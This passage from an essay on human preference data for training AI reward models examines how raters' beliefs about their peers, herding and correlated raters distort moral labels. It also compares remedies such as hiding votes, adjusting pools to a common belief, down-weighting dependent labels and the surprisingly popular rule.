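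| Fix | Seconds to read a figure | People move toward displayed majorities | A shared figure makes labels more comparable |
| Vary | About 2,000 labels per topic, or 8,000 to 10,000 with real samples of ten | Random figures change moral answers | Correcting for λ improves a reward model |
| Measure | One short question per comparison | People can give opinions and forecasts separately | The stated opinion is free of the forecast's influence |
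| Answer, then reveal | A second answer, plus a comparison group | Some people change moral verdicts after a reveal | First answers make better training data |
| Discuss, then vote | Many hours of meetings | Agreement was higher, but without random assignment | The labels are better |

The best-supported recommendation is to hide other people's votes on moral comparisons. Even this relies partly on results from other tasks, because none of the direct tests involved paid raters comparing AI outputs.

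A company could hide votes on nearly all comparisons and run a small randomized test on the rest. For example, it could choose 200 contested comparisons on one topic and collect ten labels for each, half with a high figure shown and half with a low one. If raters believed the figures, these 2,000 labels would give the topic's λ to within about 0.08. At a dollar or two per label, the test would cost a few thousand dollars, or several times that with real samples of ten. If λ were close to zero, hiding votes would probably be enough. If it were large, the company would also need forecasts from its raters to find out which way their guesses were shifting the labels.

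## Combining raters who hold different beliefs about others

A company that hides votes still has to combine labels from raters who guess differently about each other. Raters who share a guess give labels that partly repeat one opinion, so 100 of their labels can contain less information than 100 independent ones. If different pools of raters guess differently, the combined result also depends on how many raters the company hired from each pool.

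### How many independent opinions the labels contain

Statisticians describe the first problem with an effective number of raters. If n raters label the same items and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two raters' labels, they count as this many independent raters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of n labels with pairwise correlation ρ is as uncertain as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent labels. Five raters with a correlation of 0.3 therefore count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2.3 independent raters. Twenty count as about 3.0, and no number of them would count as more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

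Raters also agree when one answer is clearly better, and that agreement doesn't lose information. So ρ should cover only agreement that the answers themselves don't explain. When there is an answer key, researchers can correlate the raters' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this with nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators served as the key. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

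*SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 AI judges of product labels provided only about as much information as 2.6 independent judges would. The correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 if they came from the same model family and 0.34 if they didn't. Human raters from the same pool may also tend to make the same errors. If so, a company would learn more from a few raters from a new pool than from many extra raters from the old one. Moral comparisons have no answer key, so the company couldn't measure errors directly, but it could check whether two raters from the same pool agree more often than two from different pools.

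When judgments are correlated, it takes more of them to interpret a close vote. Under the formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), a company needs about 1,050 independent judgments for a 90% chance of detecting that a 55–45 preference isn't an even split. If the judgments come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, it needs about 2.2 times as many, or about 2,300.

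### Estimates that converge and votes that snowball

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing each other's answers affects a group's accuracy. They recruited 144 students in Zurich, in 12 groups of 12, and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Students sat in separate cubicles and estimated each answer five times. Between rounds, they learned nothing about the others' estimates on two questions, saw the group's average on two, and saw everyone's estimates on two. The researchers paid only for accuracy, so nobody earned more by agreeing.

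When students saw others' estimates, their own estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, so the group would have been more likely to mislead someone consulting it.

It was reasonable for the students to look at each other's estimates, because doing so made them more accurate on average, even though the group gained nothing. The squared error of a group's average equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. Diversity fell sharply and the group's error hardly changed, so the average individual error must have fallen. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces earlier results of this kind with a model and concludes that social influence can help or harm, depending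 on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start.

The students' first estimates are especially relevant to raters who never see a vote. These estimates seemed to be less spread out on questions where students would later see each other's answers. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have expected to feel uneasy if their published estimates were far from the rest. If so, expecting to be compared made their estimates less diverse before they had seen any answers to the question.

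In the second experiment, on votes that arrive one after another, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013, *Social influence bias*) randomly changed the initial ratings of comments on a news site. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a raised rating was 32% more likely to rate it favorably, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average. A lowered rating attracted more negative votes, but also enough positive votes from people correcting it to cancel the effect.

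Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that changed opinions explain at least a significant part of the effect of the raised ratings, and that the researchers found little evidence that these ratings attracted a different kind of voter. A later votes-first dataset would therefore contain more agreement than its voters started with. The asymmetry also complicates estimating susceptibility (λ) by showing people high and low figures, because they may not respond equally to both.

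Herding appeared for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT or general news. *Culling the herd* (2016), an experiment on a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that herding affects ratings less when people have outside information about quality. A rater comparing two new answers about a nursing exam has no reviews to consult, though she does have her own convictions.

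Neither Lorenz and colleagues nor Muchnik and colleagues tested moral labels for AI. Lorenz and colleagues presume that herding is stronger where no correct answer exists, but they tested only factual questions. Their results apply to preference data mainly as a caution that agreement and confidence can both rise without the answer improving.

### Two pools with the same private views

The second problem remains even if raters never see a vote. In both pools from the earlier example, 55% of raters privately favor answer A and λ is 0.5. Raters in the first pool believe that 80% of their colleagues choose A, and they give A 71% of their labels. Raters in the second believe that 20% do, and they give A 38%.

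Changing only how many labels the company buys from each pool can change whether A gets a majority. If the pools supply equal numbers of labels, A gets about 55% of the total. If the first pool supplies three times as many as the second, A gets about 63%. If the second supplies three times as many as the first, A gets about 46%. With β = 10, as in the earlier training example, the chatbot would give A about 99% of the time when the first pool supplies more labels and about 18% of the time when the second does.

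If a pool is equally likely to hold either belief, the labels of two raters from the same pool correlate at about 0.11 just because the raters share a belief. A hundred raters from one pool then provide only about as much information as eight raters from separate pools.

A comparison of the two pools would show a gap of 33 points. If one pool worked in Kenya and the other in the Philippines, a researcher could easily mistake the gap for a difference in cultural values, even though the two groups privately agree. The same mistake could happen with pools that differ in age, religion or politics.

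Norm-shift experiments show how easily such a gap could arise. Deutchman and colleagues gave two groups different information about how common a behavior was. This changed the groups' beliefs about others' moral views much more than it changed their own judgments. A label that mixes those beliefs with the groups' own judgments would exaggerate their moral disagreement.

Beliefs about others can also hide a disagreement between pools. Suppose 45% of one pool privately favor A, but its members believe that 80% of their colleagues choose it. In another pool, 62% privately favor A, and members expect an even split. Both pools give A 62% of their labels, although only the second has a private majority for A. Pools can also differ in λ. If 55% of each pool privately favor A and members of both believe that 80% of their colleagues choose it, A gets 63% of the labels from a pool with a λ of 0.25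 and 78% from one with a λ of 0.75.

Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that when groups' labels differ because they understood the task instructions differently, a company should fix the task, not train a separate model for each group. Psychologists look for such problems by comparing people from two groups who give similar answers overall and checking whether they differ on a particular item. This method could reveal a belief about peers that affects only a few comparisons, but it would miss one that leads raters to favor caution throughout, because that belief would also shift the overall answers used to match people.

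People in different places disagree about moral questions, and cultural or demographic differences in preference data can reflect that. But a difference between pools of raters is evidence of different values only if the researcher can rule out different beliefs about peers as the cause.

### Ways to combine the pools

The table shows what several remedies would do when the first pool supplies three times as many labels as the second. The private share for A is 55%.

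| Method | What the company needs | Combined share for A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every label equally | Nothing | 63% | The result depends on the mix of pools |
| Keep pool and date with each label | Better records | 63% | It corrects nothing by itself |
| Adjust to a common belief | Forecasts from each pool and an estimate of λ | 55% | An error in λ can create a false gap |
| Model each rater's susceptibility | Randomly varied figures and many labels per rater | 55% | Most raters label too few items |
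| Down-weight dependent labels | An estimate of ρ | 55% | It can't correct a belief that all pools share |
| Report separate results | Pool records | 71% and 38% | Readers may mistake the gap for values |

Recording each label's rater pool and date takes almost no effort, and the other remedies depend on these or similar records. The date matters because raters' beliefs change. If a vendor holds a calibration meeting in March and its labels on similar comparisons become more cautious in April, the company has a reason to investigate. The company should also record the version of the instructions and anything the rater saw about other raters.

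To adjust the pools to a common belief, the company takes the log odds of each pool's labels and subtracts λ · logit(q), where q is the share the pool expects to choose A. It then adds the same term with q set to the common belief. If the common belief is 50%, the added term is zero. The first pool's log odds become 0.89 − 0.69 = 0.20, and the second's become −0.49 + 0.69 = 0.20. Both correspond to 55%, so the combined result no longer depends on the mix of pools.

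The accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of λ. If the company used 0.25 instead of the true 0.5, the pools would come out at 63% and 46%, and half of the false gap in log odds would remain. If it used 1, the pools would come out at 38% and 71%, reversing the original gap. The randomized test in the previous section would be precise enough to avoid errors of this size if raters believed the figures, but a value borrowed from an experiment on Reddit posts or bank robbers would not be precise enough.

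*Quantifying herding effects in crowd wisdom* offers some precedent for such corrections, with a model that separates the influence of earlier ratings from the underlying value of products. But we found no study that adjusted preference labels from different pools to a common belief, so we don't know whether doing so improves a reward model.

A single λ may also be wrong for a pool whose members differ. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, model people who see the average rating so far and submit a weighted mix of that average and their own opinion. In the long run, however many people rate, the average rating matches the average private opinion only if people's susceptibility to the rating they see is unrelated to their opinions.

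For example, suppose raters score a cautious answer from 0 to 100. Half privately give it 80 but put 60% of the weight on the displayed average when they report a score. The other half privately give it 40 and put only 20% of the weight on the displayed average. The private mean is 60, but the displayed average settles at about 53 because the raters who dislike the answer are less influenced by it. If the company corrected every score using the mean weight of 40%, it would still get about 53. To recover the private mean, it would have to know which raters are more influenced by the displayed average.

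Kontalexi and colleagues also consider raters whose susceptibility depends on how far their own opinion is from the average. A polarized group can then have two stable averages. In simulations, the same 10,000 raters settled on one or the other depending on the order they arrived in. Later reweighting could not recover the private mean without a record of that order and of what each rater saw.

Measuring each rater's susceptibility takes a lot of data. If a rater judged 200 closely matched comparisons, half with a high figure displayed and half with a low one, her λ would still be uncertain by about ±0.2. A statistical model can reduce the uncertainty by pulling each rater's estimate toward the pool's average, but that works poorly for the unusual raters the company most needs to identify. Measuring susceptibility individually therefore seems realistic only for long-term raters.

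Down-weighting is simpler. With a correlation of 0.11, 300 raters from the first pool count as about 8.8 independent raters, and 100 from the second count as about 8.4. The pools therefore have nearly equal influence, and the combined share returns to 55%. That result is partly luck, because the pools' beliefs err in opposite directions. If the second pool expected an even split, equal influence would put A's share at 63%. If both pools expected 80%, A's share would be 71% under any weights.

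Kohli's results also suggest expecting only modest gains from reweighting. He tried two standard ways of reweighting the AI judges, one by their accuracy and one by their estimated patterns of error. Even when given the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Down-weighting is useful for showing a developer how little evidence the labels provide, but it can't add opinions that weren't collected.

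Reporting separate results is the most honest choice if the company hasn't measured λ. It should publish each pool's forecasts next to its labels, so readers can see that the pool giving A 71% also expected 80%. A company training one chatbot still has to choose a single reward, but it could check whether that choice changes the chatbot's behavior. If both pools' labels lead to the same advice, the disagreement matters less.

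### Does adjustment erase real norms?

A serious objection for some questions is that a community's shared expectations are part of its morality, and that subtracting them leaves the opinions of imaginary people who don't know their neighbors. In the United States, people tip hairdressers but not dentists, only because that is what people there do and expect. A rater who prefers an answer that advises tipping the hairdresser should use her belief about what others do. If the company adjusted that belief to 50%, it would be asking what she would advise in a country where nobody knew whether people tip.

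Bicchieri's distinction between social and moral norms helps in deciding whether raters' beliefs about others should count. They should count in judgments about etiquette and other social norms, but a judgment that changes with what the rater thinks most others chose is less likely to express a moral norm. The experiments support this distinction only as a difference of degree, so a company would have to decide for each topic whether to include these beliefs.

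The objection is much weaker when the belief is false. A company can check this by privately asking members of the community for their own views. If a pool of raters expects 80% to choose A and 80% privately favor it, the expectation reflects a real consensus. If only 55% favor it, adjusting the pool's judgments to a belief of 55% corrects a mistake about the community while preserving the community's actual opinion. Using the true share seems better than using 50% for everyone, since it doesn't assume that people know nothing about each other's views.

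However, a norm can be real even if few people privately endorse it. For example, most customers might dislike tipping but do it because they expect disapproval if they don't. A visitor who asks a chatbot for advice needs to know about that disapproval. In that case, the company should record what people expect from each other separately from what they think is right, because a single adjusted label can't represent both.

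The case for adjustment also depends on who the others are. The rater in the nursing-exam example is guessing about colleagues hired by the same vendor, perhaps from a page of guidelines, so removing the guess's influence erases nothing about her community. Adjustment is hardest to defend for raters who exercise authority, because the company would be replacing the votes they cast with votes that a formula predicts. If Calcott and Cushman are right that learning others' judgments can change people's values, the adjusted labels may also describe views the raters no longer hold.

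### The surprisingly popular rule

Forecasts can also help choose an answer without an estimate of λ. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people to give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

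Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who know this also know that many others will get it wrong. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. The average forecast for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual share of people who say yes, and the rule correctly picks "no".

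The argument for the rule uses two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People know both figures but not which world they are in, so their forecasts fall between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say yes, which is less than predicted. *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) states the rule as a comparison of an answer's actual share with its average predicted share, and adapts it to combine AI classifiers on data with known labels.

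Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where forecasts were mostly close to an even split and the rule rarely overturned the majority.

They suggest that the rule could also settle questions of artistic merit and legal disputes. But in their test with artworks, participants judged the market price, which has a correct answer, and not whether the art was good. The proof also assumes that one answer is correct and that the votes would have been different if a different answer had been correct.

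It is unclear what a surprising vote is evidence of when there is no agreed right answer. Suppose everyone expects 5% of raters to say that the nursing student should be publicly shamed, and 10% do. The rule would pick public shaming even though 90% of raters are against it. On a factual question, that 10% might know something the others don't. Here, people may only have underestimated how many raters have unusual values. Someone who believes in moral facts could reply that there is still a correct answer, but they would need a reason to think that the minority is better informed about it.

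The rule also picks opposite answers for the two pools, even though their private views are the same and only their beliefs about colleagues differ. In the first pool, A gets 71% of the labels against a forecast of 80%, so the rule picks B. In the second, A gets 38% against a forecast of 20%, so the rule picks A. If the first pool supplies three-quarters of the labels, A gets 63% against an average forecast of 65%, and the rule picks B even though most raters privately prefer A.

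The rule could still be useful for the factual parts of a comparison, such as whether an answer describes the hospital's reporting rules correctly. For the moral part, a company could use the forecast and the vote to find comparisons on which raters are badly wrong about each other. A forecast of 80% and a vote of 71% don't establish which answer is better, but they are a good reason to check that comparison before training on it.
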